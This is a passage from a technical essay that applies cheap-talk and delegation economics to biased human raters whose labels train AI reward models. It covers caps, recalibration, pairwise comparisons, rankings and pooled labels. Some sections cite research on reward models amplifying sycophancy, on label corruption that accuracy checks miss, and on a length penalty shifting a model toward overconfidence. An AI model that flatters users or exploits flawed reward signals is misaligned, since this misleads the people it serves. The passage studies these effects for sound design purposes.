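loss(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

Its derivative is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. With this cap the loss becomes

loss = b² − (4/3)b³

In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) give a form of the condition behind this result that also covers other distributions. The cap should equal the learner's best estimate of quality, given that the cap applies. At b = 0.25, the cap applies to all responses worth more than 0.5, and their average quality is 0.75.

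The cap falls as the bias rises. At b = 0.5 the cap is 0.5 and applies to every response, so the rule is equivalent to ignoring the rater. For any smaller bias, the committed learner does better than one that ignores the labels. The next table compares the learner's average losses. Ignoring the labels gives an average loss of 0.0833 whatever the bias.

| Bias, b | Most informative Crawford–Sobel equilibrium | Face-value learner | Committed learner with the best cap |
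|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0024 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0093 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0347 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0521 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1173 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 |

When the rater's bias is small, almost all of the gain comes from taking the labels at face value, and the cap adds little. At b = 0.05, taking labels at face value cuts the equilibrium loss by 85%. The cap matters when the bias is large, because a learner that takes labels at face value can then do worse than one that ignores the rater.

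Economists call this the delegation problem. A manager who knows less than a subordinate and can't tie pay to results sets limits and lets the subordinate decide within them. Ball and Gao credit Bengt Holmström with introducing the problem in 1977 and proving that an interval of permitted decisions is best in the uniform game. Melumad and Shibano extended the result in 1991 to biases that vary with the state. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) characterized the best set of permitted decisions more generally and found that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are aligned enough.

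These earlier results left open whether a rule that sometimes responds at random might do better. Randomness could deter exaggeration, since a rater with a squared loss dislikes risk. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that in the uniform game no binding rule, random or otherwise, improves on the cap of 1 − b. They also describe the capped rule in a form where the rater reports the true quality θ and the developer promises to add b, up to the cap. This form is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, because telling the truth already gets the rater the best available reward.

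*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares communication with full delegation, in which the agent chooses without any cap. It finds that delegation is better for the principal unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the uniform game, the learner's average loss under full delegation is b². In any cheap-talk equilibrium with two or more labels, the unequal intervals alone add a loss of at least b², and having only a few labels adds more. Delegation is therefore better than cheap talk at every bias at which cheap talk can convey anything, and it remains better than ignoring the rater until b reaches 0.289. Dessein also found that a principal who keeps a right of veto usually does worse, unless the conflict is extreme. A developer who delegates to raters but reserves the right to throw out labels may be making this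 mistake.

#### Keeping the promise

Commitment is hardest to keep after the labels arrive. At b = 0.25, a rater who obtains a reward of 0.60 has revealed that the response is worth 0.35, but a committed learner must still assign 0.60. The reward model does this automatically because it applies whatever formula it has. The developer, however, can see the same labels and has a strong incentive to correct them before the next training run. When labels arrive in weekly batches, the developer has a chance to do this every week. If raters expect the correction, they will inflate their labels in advance, which starts the exaggeration race.

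A fixed update rule is a commitment only until the developer changes it. A contractor hired for six weeks may reasonably treat the current rule as permanent, but a user who expects to give feedback through many versions of a product may not.

The best cap also depends on b, which the developer may not know. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, showed that a single cap for everyone is best, whatever the distribution of biases, if the principal's payoff is sufficiently concave, meaning that large errors do disproportionate harm. The principal then gains nothing by offering agents a choice of terms to make them reveal their biases. In the uniform game, the best single cap for raters with different upward biases is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², provided that no rater's bias exceeds the cap. If half of the raters are unbiased and half have a bias of 0.25,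 the cap should be about 0.82.

Moderate mistakes about the bias increase the loss only slightly. A developer who thought b was 0.15 when it was 0.25 would set the cap at 0.85 instead of 0.75, which would raise the loss from 0.042 to 0.044.

Delegation theory usually assumes that the agent already knows the state, but a rater has to read the response first, and careful reading takes effort. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into learning the state. If the effort fails, the agent would pick the decision that looks best on average. When the bias is small, the best rule has a cap and a gap around this default decision. The gap makes not learning the state worse for the agent, who must then choose something clearly too high or too low. On a rating scale, this would mean removing the middling scores that a rater might give after skimming.

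Ball and Gao also show that when the effort required to become informed falls within a certain range, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. A biased agent who stays uninformed wants a different default from the principal, so the principal can penalize ignorance with less harm to itself. This result holds only if the principal can commit to a rule and the agent must exert effort to become informed. If raters already know the quality, less bias is always better.

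#### A mediator in place of a commitment

A developer who can't make a credible promise could use a neutral mediator instead. In the version Goltsman and colleagues consider, the mediator hears the sender's report and makes a recommendation that the receiver is free to reject. In one of the best schemes, the sender tells the mediator the truth. The mediator then chooses at random between a low recommendation, which is the same for every report, and a higher one that depends on which interval the report lies in.

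The mediator must add noise to be useful, because the sender could relay or coarsen the reports without help. With noise, the mediator sometimes gives the low recommendation when the state is good, so the receiver responds to it with a higher action than the worst states warrant. Senders who have seen those states then have less reason to exaggerate.

For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, Goltsman and colleagues proved that such a mediator does better than any finite conversation between the two parties. This range includes biases above 1/4, where a single message conveys no information. Above 1/2, neither a mediator nor a binding rule can help. A labeling vendor could in principle act as the mediator between raters and developer, but it would have to scramble some labels deliberately and keep the developer from seeing the originals.

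### A learner that works out what labels mean

A recalibrating learner tracks how good the responses behind each label turned out to be and adjusts the reward to match. If responses that a rater scored 0.9 have usually turned out to be worth 0.6, the learner assigns a reward of 0.6. It doesn't commit in advance to a fixed rule, and it doesn't need to know the rater's bias.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, studied a receiver of this type over many rounds. At the start of each round, the receiver's algorithm fixes its response to every possible message. The sender then decides which message to send in each state, observes the state and sends the message. After acting, the receiver gets feedback, such as its payoff for the round. As in cheap talk, the sender makes no binding promises.

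Lin and Chen compare the sender's average payoff with a benchmark, U*, which is what the sender could earn by publicly committing to a strategy if the receiver then responded as well as possible to each message. Economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion. In the Crawford–Sobel game, the sender cannot commit to a strategy and usually earns less than U*.

How close the sender comes to U* depends on how the receiver learns. An algorithm has *no regret* if, in the long run, it does about as well on average as the best fixed way of responding to each message. Against a receiver that uses such an algorithm, the sender can earn at least U* minus an amount that shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. The sender only has to use the same strategy in every round. The receiver will learn what the messages mean, so the sender gets the benefits of commitment without having to commit.

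*No swap regret* is a stronger property. It means that, for each message and action, the receiver couldn't have gained much by switching to some other action in all the rounds where it took that action after that message. Against this receiver, the sender can't earn more than U* plus an amount that again shrinks to zero, even if the sender knows the algorithm, sees how it will respond in the next round and keeps changing strategy.

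#### Why a patient rater would be honest

In the uniform game, U* corresponds to complete honesty. Whenever the receiver's actions are right on average, the sender's expected loss is the residual variance plus b², so a sender who could commit to any strategy would reveal everything.

At b = 0.25, a rater loses 0.0625 on average when labeling honestly and 0.146 when the labels have become meaningless. The rater would like higher rewards, but a learner that keeps recalibrating will never overestimate quality for long. Lin and Chen's results cover finite numbers of states and actions, so they apply to a version of the game with a finely divided scale.

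The rater doesn't have to be literally honest. A rater who consistently halves every score conveys as much as one who reports the truth, because the learner only needs a different label for each level of quality.

At b = 0.25, if the learner believes the rater, the rater can still reduce their own loss on one response from 0.0625 to zero by adding 0.25 to the label. But the exaggeration leads the learner to discount that label slightly in future, and a rater who keeps exaggerating eventually gains nothing by it.

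The result doesn't apply to a committed learner, because its rewards needn't equal the average quality behind each label. With the best cap, the rater gets exactly the reward they want for every response below the cap, which leaves the learner worse off on those responses.

#### How a rater could exploit a simpler algorithm

Many common learning algorithms have no regret but lack the stronger property. Lin and Chen examine one such group, *mean-based* algorithms, which nearly always choose the action with the best total payoff so far for a given message. The group includes multiplicative weights, a standard method that shifts probability towards actions that have done well.

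Lin and Chen's example has two states, A and B, and three actions. One action suits state A, one suits state B, and the third is a safe choice that gives the receiver nothing in either state. The sender wants the safe choice in state B. In the first half of the game, the sender truthfully uses message 1 for state A and message 2 for state B. In the second half, the sender swaps the two messages.

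After the swap, message 1 means B. The action that suits A had built up only a small positive total under this message, and soon loses it. The action that suits B did badly under message 1 throughout the first half, so its total is still negative. The receiver therefore chooses the safe action for most of the second half, which is when the sender wants it. Lin and Chen proved that the sender can get significantly more than U* in this way.

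A rater could try something similar by building a reliable record and then changing what the labels mean. A learner that gave more weight to recent labels would adjust sooner, but Lin and Chen's guarantee is for algorithms with no swap regret, and giving recent labels more weight doesn't ensure that.

Even the stronger guarantee may take effect slowly. Lin and Chen give an algorithm whose average swap regret is on the order of A√(S/T), where A is the number of actions, S the number of messages and T the number of rounds. With ten possible rewards, ten labels and 100,000 rounds, this is 0.1, larger than most of the losses in the tables above. The formula leaves out constant factors and describes the worst case, so a learner may do much better in practice. But it guarantees nothing useful when a rater submits only a few thousand labels.

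#### The missing outcomes

The greater obstacle is a lack of feedback. To learn that a rater's 0.9 usually means 0.6, the learner has to find out how good the responses were. Lin and Chen allow this feedback to take several forms, including noisy estimates of the payoff, but the algorithm needs enough of it to keep its regret low. Reward models mostly get no such feedback, because they learn from labels when nobody has measured the quality of the responses in another way.

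A partial exception arises when the developer can check some labels, by running a program to see whether it works or by having trusted staff grade a sample of responses. The learner could then estimate how a rater uses the scale on the checked items and apply the same correction elsewhere. The correction would fail if the rater could recognize the checked items or had a stake only in the unchecked ones. For example, an expert might rate arithmetic honestly and shade labels only on questions about professional advice.

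A learner without outcome data could still use what it knows about the overall distribution of quality. It could rank all of a rater's labels and assign rewards by rank, so that the top tenth always get rewards between 0.9 and 1. Adding 0.25 to every label would then leave the rewards unchanged. A rater with the same bias for every response could do no better than to rank them correctly, because the rater can change only which response gets which reward. This method depends on the rater seeing a representative batch, and it doesn't protect against a rater who favours one kind of response over another, since that bias changes the order.

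### Raters who are unsure of the learner, or dislike lying

So far the rater has known exactly what the learner does with a label. In practice a rater may not know whether the developer corrects for bias. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, considered a sender whose receiver is naive with probability α and otherwise strategic. They assumed that the scale has no upper limit. In their equilibrium with squared losses, the sender in state θ reports

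θ + b/α

A naive learner believes the rater's report, while a strategic one subtracts b/α and recovers θ exactly. Raters therefore exaggerate only up to a point if some learners never correct for it.

Suppose the rater raises the label slightly. A strategic learner then assigns a reward slightly above θ, which the rater likes because it is closer to θ + b. A naive learner was already assigning more than the rater wanted and now overshoots further. The expected gain and loss cancel when the rater inflates the label by b/α, where α is the chance that the learner is naive. The smaller α is, the larger the overshoot has to be. With b = 0.1, a rater who thinks half of all learners are naive adds 0.2, and one who thinks a tenth are naive adds 1.

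Only the rater's belief about the learner's rule matters here. Kartik and colleagues note that the equilibrium works the same way if the sender wrongly thinks the receiver might be naive. A developer that corrects for bias would therefore get more informative labels from raters who suspect it doesn't.

They also examined a sender who addresses many receivers at once and cares about their average response. The equivalent rater would be one whose labels train several reward models, only some of which correct for bias. With b = 0.1 and a quarter of the models naive, the rater adds 0.4. The naive models assign θ + 0.4 and the others correctly assign θ, so only the naive models are in error. The average is θ + 0.1, exactly what the rater wants.

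Ottaviani and Squintani worked out what happens when the scale is bounded. Inflated labels eventually reach the top, so the sender reveals low states exactly and groups high ones together. With b = 0.05 and α = 0.5, a rater adds 0.1 to every response worth less than 0.88 and gives the top label to the rest. The labels then explain 99.8% of the variance in response value, compared with 81% when the learner is certain to be strategic. If α falls to 0.25, the rater adds 0.2 to every response worth less than 0.80 and gives the top label to the rest.

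Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that educating naive receivers can reduce how much information senders reveal. It also hurts the receivers who remain naive, because senders exaggerate more when fewer receivers are naive. At α = 0.5, a naive learner's error on most responses is 0.1, twice what it would be if all learners were naive. If some developers start to correct for bias, those who don't may get worse labels.

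A dislike of lying has a similar effect. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a lying cost of k times the squared distance between the report and the truth to the uniform game, so messages are no longer cheap talk. The cost might represent discomfort, the effort of fabricating evidence or the risk of a penalty after an audit. For raters, k would be higher if the developer checked some labels against trusted ones and penalized large discrepancies.

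In the equilibria that Kartik studied, almost every sender exaggerates despite the penalty for lying. The receiver expects exaggeration and discounts for it, so they would take a truthful report to mean that the sender had seen a lower state. Each low state gets its own report, but the highest states share the top of the scale because senders run out of higher reports to make. As the size of the penalty, k, grows, reports approach the truth.

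When b = 0.25, labels convey nothing if lying carries no penalty. Suppose k is also 0.25, meaning that a given distance from the truth matters to the rater a quarter as much as the same distance from the reward they want. Kartik's equations then give an equilibrium in which the rater labels a response worth 0.10 as 0.48. Every response worth less than about 0.275 gets its own label, and all the others get the top one. The explained share is about 62%. In general, a lying penalty of k raises the bias at which labels become uninformative from 1/4 to k + 1/4.

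Kartik also showed that a receiver who is naive with probability q has an effect like that of a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q), except that the cost is lowest when the sender reports their preferred action instead of the truth. A one-in-five chance that the learner is naive thus corresponds to k = 0.25.

Raters' aversion to lying also weakens the case for delegation. Dessein found that delegation is better when the bias is small, because cheap talk loses so much information. Kartik proved that if k is at least 1/4, communication is better than full delegation for every bias below 3/16, and his numerical calculations extend this to all biases. In the example with b and k both equal to 0.25, a learner that interprets the labels strategically has an average loss of 0.032, compared with 0.0625 under full delegation. If raters mind lying this much, a developer has less reason to promise to take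 their labels at face value and more reason to work out what the labels mean.

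## Comparing two responses instead of scoring one

In the last two sections, raters reported how good a single response was. In most preference data, a rater instead sees two responses, A and B, and picks one. The learner's task is to estimate d, A's quality minus B's. Suppose d is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the rater wants the learner's estimate to be d + b. A positive b means the rater favours A for a reason other than quality. For example, a financial adviser might favour A because it refers the client to a licensed professional.

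### One binary label

An honest rater picks A whenever d is above 0, and this one label explains 75% of the variance in d. The share a biased label explains depends on how the learner uses it.

Some learners only reinforce the winner, setting the learned difference to a fixed amount, s, if A wins and to −s if B wins. These two values are equally far from zero, so the rater picks A whenever d + b is positive. With b = 0.3, the rater picks the worse response only when d is between −0.3 and 0, which happens in 15% of pairs.

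A learner that recalibrates uses a graded reward instead. It sets the learned difference to the average d among pairs that get the same label. If the rater switches from B to A at d = t, these averages are (t − 1)/2 and (t + 1)/2, and the point halfway between them is t/2. A rater at the switching point must be indifferent, so

t + b = t/2, which gives t = −2b

With b = 0.3, the switch moves to −0.6. The learner discounts a vote for A and estimates the difference at only 0.2, but it treats a vote for B as strong evidence and estimates −0.8. A vote for B would therefore push the estimate so far toward B that the rater picks A even when B is better by 0.5.

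The explained share is 0.75(1 − b²) for the first learner and 0.75(1 − 4b²) for the second.

| Bias, b | Learner only reinforces the winner | Learner uses a graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The graded learner's labels stop carrying information at b = 1/2, which is a quarter of the range of d, as in the Crawford–Sobel game. The first learner does better because its fixed reward works as a commitment. If b were 0.3 and it started to recalibrate, the point where the rater switches labels would move from −0.3 to −0.45, then to −0.525, halving the distance to −0.6 each time.

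A rater also can't exaggerate with a single binary label. A rater who slightly prefers A and one who strongly prefers A both click "A", and a learner with a fixed reward treats them alike. With numerical scores, a rater can add b to every difference, up to the maximum of 1. If the learner treats the scores as accurate, its average loss at b = 0.3 is 0.081, compared with 0.126 for binary labels and the best fixed reward, because scores contain more detail. At b = 0.6, binary labels do better, with a loss of 0.231 compared with 0.288 for scores. Binary labels have the lower loss only when the rater's bias is above about 0.46.

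### How label frequencies become reward sizes

This protection weakens when the learner fits many labels together, because the Bradley–Terry gap then settles at a value that depends on p, the share of labels that favour A. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the standard formula, the log-odds of the label:

r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

| Share choosing A | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
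| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite value |

Together, many binary labels therefore work like a numerical score. Ten labels on similar pairs can produce eleven frequencies, and a rater who knows the rule can aim for the one that gives the gap they want. If honest labels would favour A 60% of the time, choosing A 75% of the time raises the gap from 0.41 to 1.10. If the rater never chooses B, the gap keeps growing until training stops or some other part of the procedure limits it.

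Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses. The learner has to infer how often one response is preferred from pairs that look alike to it, so a rater influences how it scores kinds of response. Suppose that in every pair one response refers the client to a professional, and that this is the only difference the learner can detect. A rater with b = 0.3 who votes for whichever response they prefer chooses the referral 65% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.62. A rater with the same bias who chooses the other response only when it is better by more than 0.5 raises the share to 75% and the gap to 1.10. This rater votes against their own preference in only 10% of pairs, and those are fairly close calls, where a suspicious label is harder to spot.

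How often raters prefer a response is also a poor measure of how important the difference is. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting a spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would assign both improvements the same value. A rater with a stake in a minor matter, such as the use of headings, can make it look as important as a medical error by consistently choosing the response they favor on that matter.

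A few pairs with strong preferences can also outweigh many with mild ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies pairs in which one response agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average log-odds of choosing the agreeable response determines which kind of response gets the higher average reward. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable response 60% of the time in nine such pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds is about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average, even though raters choose agreement more often in nine of the ten pairs. A rater who wanted to shift the average could do so by always choosing the same way on a few kinds of pair.

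The usual accuracy checks may miss such changes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted increasing shares of the training labels for reward models of different sizes. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the models' accuracy at picking the preferred response. The log-odds formula gives a similar result. If 90% of labels favour the better response, reversing one label in six lowers that share to 77% and the gap from 2.20 to 1.19, without changing which response scores higher. Wu's corruption was not strategic, but an accuracy score would be equally poor at catching a rater who changes the size of a gap without reversing it.

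A different loss function can limit exaggeration. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes identity preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs and replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. The loss for each pair is (gap − 1)², where the gap is the winner's implied reward minus the loser's. If A wins with probability p, the average loss is lowest when the gap in favour of A is 2p − 1, so even a rater who always picks A can't push it above 1. This works like the cap on rewards in the previous section, although it also compresses gaps that should be large.

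### Pairs matched on the rater's interest

Often a rater's bias attaches to one attribute of a response, such as its length, tone or political slant. Let x be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The rater wants each response's reward to be θ + bx, so the difference they want is

d + b(x_A − x_B)

If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the second term is zero. The rater then shares the developer's interest and picks the better response, whatever the size of b. A developer who suspects that financial advisers favour referrals could show them only pairs in which both responses refer the client or neither does.

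Matched pairs can't teach the reward model how the attribute itself should affect the reward. Shapira and colleagues note that only mixed pairs, in which one response has the attribute and the other doesn't, directly shift the relative reward of the two groups. But the language model will produce both kinds of response during reinforcement learning, and the reward model must score them. If the labels don't determine those scores, the inductive biases of the learning procedure will. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between a standard reward model's scores and response length, even though its training data had no explicit preference for length.

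A weaker method is to keep mixed pairs but balance them, so that the longer response wins as often as it loses. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tried this on several datasets. Balancing reduced the correlation between reward and length on Stack, but a strong correlation remained on RLCD. It can also remove a preference that raters are right to have, since some questions need long answers.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives an example of overcorrection. It gave less weight to pairs in which the longer response won and more to pairs in which it lost. On the RM-Bench benchmark, accuracy rose by 30 percentage points on hard cases, where the better response is the plainer one. It fell by 41 points, to 46%, on easy cases, where the better response is the more elaborate one. The experiment tested what length alone could do, and a carefully tuned correction would probably do less damage.

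The developer also has to match on the right attribute. A political slant may show in a response's tone, sources and vocabulary, so when two responses match on one of these, a rater may still favour a slant in another. Bias can also shift between features when raters aren't strategic. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized length while training a language model by reinforcement learning. The responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature. The developer therefore has to examine the language model's outputs after training it against the corrected reward.

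To learn the value of the attribute, a developer could have raters without a stake judge the mixed pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes an editing procedure for isolating a single feature. The procedure rewrites a response to add or remove, say, jargon, then rewrites it again to produce a comparison version, so that both versions contain similar side effects of rewriting. The study collected human judgments on 100 such pairs for each feature. A rater with a stake in jargon would judge these pairs poorly, but could still judge pairs with equal amounts of jargon well.

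### Why rankings can survive a large bias

A matched pair is the simplest case of what economists call comparative cheap talk. In *Comparative cheap talk* (2007), Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied a sender who knows about several issues and wants the receiver to overestimate all of them. In one of their examples, a professor exaggerates every student's ability but can still credibly say which student is better.

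Suppose that two responses have independent qualities, each uniform between 0 and 1, and that the rater says which is better. On average, the better of two such responses is worth 2/3 and the worse one 1/3, so the learner assigns those rewards. The rater wants both rewards to be b above the true quality. If θ_1 is the higher quality and θ_2 the lower, swapping the ranking would increase the rater's total squared loss by

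(2/3)(θ_1 − θ_2)

The bias doesn't appear in this expression. The rater wants both rewards to be higher, but can raise one only by lowering the other, and prefers to give the higher reward to the better response. The ranking is therefore credible even when b is 1, four times the bias at which a score for a single response carries no information.

Longer rankings convey more about each response. If N responses have independent qualities distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the one ranked jth from the bottom has an average quality of j/(N + 1). A full ranking therefore explains (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the variance in each response's quality, which is a third for two responses, two thirds for five and 90% for nineteen. The next table compares this with separate scores in the most informative Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

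| Bias shared by all responses | Explained by separate scores | Smallest ranking that explains more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 50 responses |
| 0.02 | 92% | 25 responses |
| 0.05 | 81% | 10 responses |
| 0.10 | 63% | 5 responses |
| 0.15 | 48% | 3 responses |
| 0.20 or more | 27% or less | 2 responses |

If the responses' qualities have a common component, a ranking can't reveal it. For example, a ranking doesn't show whether every response to a difficult prompt was bad. This matters little for reinforcement learning, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which language model is optimal.

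Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result requires two conditions. The first is that both parties gain more from a higher reward when the response is better. An adviser who wanted the model to give bad pension advice would violate this condition, so that adviser's rankings of pension answers wouldn't be credible. Matching wouldn't help either, because the attribute the adviser dislikes is quality itself. The second is symmetry, which means that the rater's bias, the importance the rater gives to each response and the distribution of quality must be the same, or nearly the same, for all responses.

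### What unequal stakes do to a comparison

If the rater's bias is b_1 for the first response and b_2 for the second, only the common part cancels in a comparison. Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that, with independent uniform qualities, a ranking adjusted by a constant remains informative as long as the two biases differ by less than 1/2. The graded learner above has the same limit, but a comparison loses information faster here as the biases diverge, because close pairs are more common. When the biases differ by 0.3, their formula implies that the rater chooses the disfavoured response only if it is better by about 0.67, which happens in 6% of pairs. The label then explains about 21% of the variance in the quality difference, compared with 48% when that difference is uniform.

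Communication can remain possible with a larger gap if the learner adjusts the two rewards separately. In an example with biases of 1 and 1/4, one message leads to rewards of 0.54 and 0.11, and the other to rewards of 0.49 and 0.61. The sender can raise the second reward by 0.5 only by giving up 0.05 on the first, where each point matters much more to the sender. This tradeoff keeps the sender honest about the second response, even though a separate score for that response would convey no information. A Bradley–Terry learner can't use this arrangement when it moves the two rewards by equal amounts in opposite directions.

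A rater may also care more about one response than another. If the bias is 1/2 on both, the ranking can still be informative as long as neither response matters to the rater more than three times as much as the other. This limit falls as the shared bias grows, reaching 5/3 when the bias is 1.

Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, attribute limits on communication to the fact that a statement about one issue often reveals information about others. In a related working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, they proved that when the conflict is large enough, informative equilibria depend on knife-edge assumptions. This is compatible with Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result because exact symmetry is a knife-edge assumption. Communication survives a small enough asymmetry at any given bias, but once the asymmetry is fixed, a large enough bias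 can end it.

The theorem discussed earlier, from Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), covers senders whose wishes don't depend on the truth. It doesn't require symmetry, but it assumes that the receiver knows those wishes. In their example, a news network wants its audience to think two political scandals are serious, but cares four times as much about the first. If the seriousness of each scandal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the following messages form an equilibrium.

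| Message | Estimate for scandal 1 | Estimate for scandal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Network plays up scandal 1 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Network plays up scandal 2 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The audience discounts the network's claims about its favourite scandal but takes its claims about the other one seriously. Both messages give the network the same total payoff, so it has no reason to lie. The messages explain 69% of the variance in how serious the other scandal is, but only 4% for the favourite. A partisan rater's labels could likewise be useful mainly for responses that matter little to the rater's cause.

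The earlier doubts about this theorem's robustness arise because the network is indifferent between the two messages in every state. As Wolitzky notes, even a slight private preference for one outcome could then determine the message, leaving it unrelated to the facts. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2025) partly answered these doubts for games with only two states. They found that some of these equilibria survive if the sender's preferences depend slightly on the state, and that at least one of them gives the sender the highest payoff possible in any equilibrium. Chakraborty and Harbaugh also showed that some communication remains if the chance that the sender's preferences differ from what the receiver expects is small.

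The symmetric ranking is more robust, because a rater who cares about quality strictly prefers to rank truthfully unless the two responses are equally good. Matching responses so that the rater has an equal stake in each therefore seems safer for a developer than estimating unequal stakes and correcting for them.

### Ranking several responses or giving them scores

Developers can also ask for a ranking of several responses to the same prompt. Raheja and Pochhi describe the usual model for such data, Plackett–Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response in the set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Each choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, extended to more than two options.

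A longer ranking is more informative when the rater's bias is the same for every response, but if the rater favours one response in particular, it also gives more room to exaggerate. Suppose a learner gives nine responses rewards from 0.1 to 0.9 according to rank, and these match their true qualities when the rater ranks honestly. The rater has a bias of 0.25 towards a response worth 0.4 and none towards the others. The rater's best ranking moves the favourite up two places, to 0.6, and pushes two better responses down by 0.1 each. Moving it up a third place would take it slightly past the 0.65 the rater wants and push down another good response. With a numerical score, the rater could add the full 0.25 without affecting any other response.

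Raters can also exaggerate by reporting ties. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a professor recommending three students to an employer who hires anyone with an expected quality above 0.6. A full ranking gives the students expected qualities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the employer hires only one. If the professor says that the top two are equally good, each has an expected quality of 0.625 and the employer hires both. A rater could do the same if a developer used every response above some reward threshold for further training. Asking for a strict ranking would prevent this.

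The option to reject every response can distort even a simple recommendation. *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che et al., studies an adviser who agrees with a decision maker about which option is best but disagrees about when to reject them all. If the adviser always recommended the best option, the decision maker would find some recommendations more convincing than others. So the adviser sometimes passes over the best option for one the decision maker is more likely to accept. Raters could have the same incentive if developers discard pairs whose preferred response still looks poor.

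Numerical scores have the advantage of showing how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method using only "better" or "worse" labels can always find the model a developer would most prefer, because such labels don't show whether an improvement on one prompt is worth a loss on another. They asked five labelers how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices.

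The labelers stated these amounts without having to pay them, so their answers were cheap talk. Whitfill and Slocum's learner fits each stated amount directly, which would let a rater with a stake in the outcome exaggerate freely. Their suggestion to divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation limits this, because multiplying every amount by ten would then have no effect. They also describe the amounts as shares of a fixed budget across all prompts, so claiming more for one improvement leaves less for the others. As with a ranking, a rater who wants everything scored higher then gains nothing by exaggerating, but one who cares about a particular kind of response can still assign most of the budget to it.

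## Many raters training one model

Developers usually pool labels from many raters, so each rater controls only part of the result. Suppose the learner sets a response's reward to the average of k reports, and every other rater honestly reports its quality, θ. A rater who wants the reward to be θ + b must report θ + kb, because averaging divides any exaggeration by k. With ten raters and a bias of 0.05, the rater has to add 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rater can do this only when the response's quality is 0.5 or less. If the quality is 0.8, a report of 1 raises the average by only 0.02.

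Pooling therefore reduces a single rater's influence but encourages raters to tell larger lies. It doesn't protect against a bias that all the raters share, since ten raters who each add 0.05 raise the average by 0.05, just as one rater would.

When two raters have opposed biases, each exaggerates in response to the other until one reaches an end of the scale, and the other then determines the average. Suppose both see a response worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the first wants a reward of 0.65 and the second wants 0.55. The first ends up reporting 1 and can go no higher, so the second reports 0.1 and gets the average they want, 0.55. If the response is worth 0.3 and the biases are the same, the second ends up reporting 0, and the first reports 0.7 to get an average of 0.35.

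### Medians in one dimension and in many

Using the median instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five raters want rewards of 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. Their honest reports average 0.54, and the last rater can raise the average to 0.61 by reporting 1. The median of the honest reports is 0.55, and the last rater can change it only by reporting less than 0.55, which lowers it. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Hervé Moulin's 1980 work for this property of medians.

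Here, an honest rater reports the reward they want, θ + b, rather than the quality θ. The median limits the effect of a biased minority, but if most raters share a bias, the median includes it.

A reward model has to weigh many features at once, and medians can then fail. Suppose three raters care about brevity and warmth, and the developer must choose between a brief model and a warm one. The learner takes the median weight on each feature and deploys the model whose feature has the larger median.

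| | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Brief |
| Rater 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Warm |
| Rater 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Warm |
| Median if all are honest | 0.4 | 0.5 | Warm |
| Median if rater 1 reports 1 and 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Brief |

Rater 1's lie moves the median for brevity from 0.4, the rater's true weight, to 0.7. The rater cares about which model the developer deploys, and that depends on how the two medians compare. If the rater cared about the weight itself, the lie would be a mistake.

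### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

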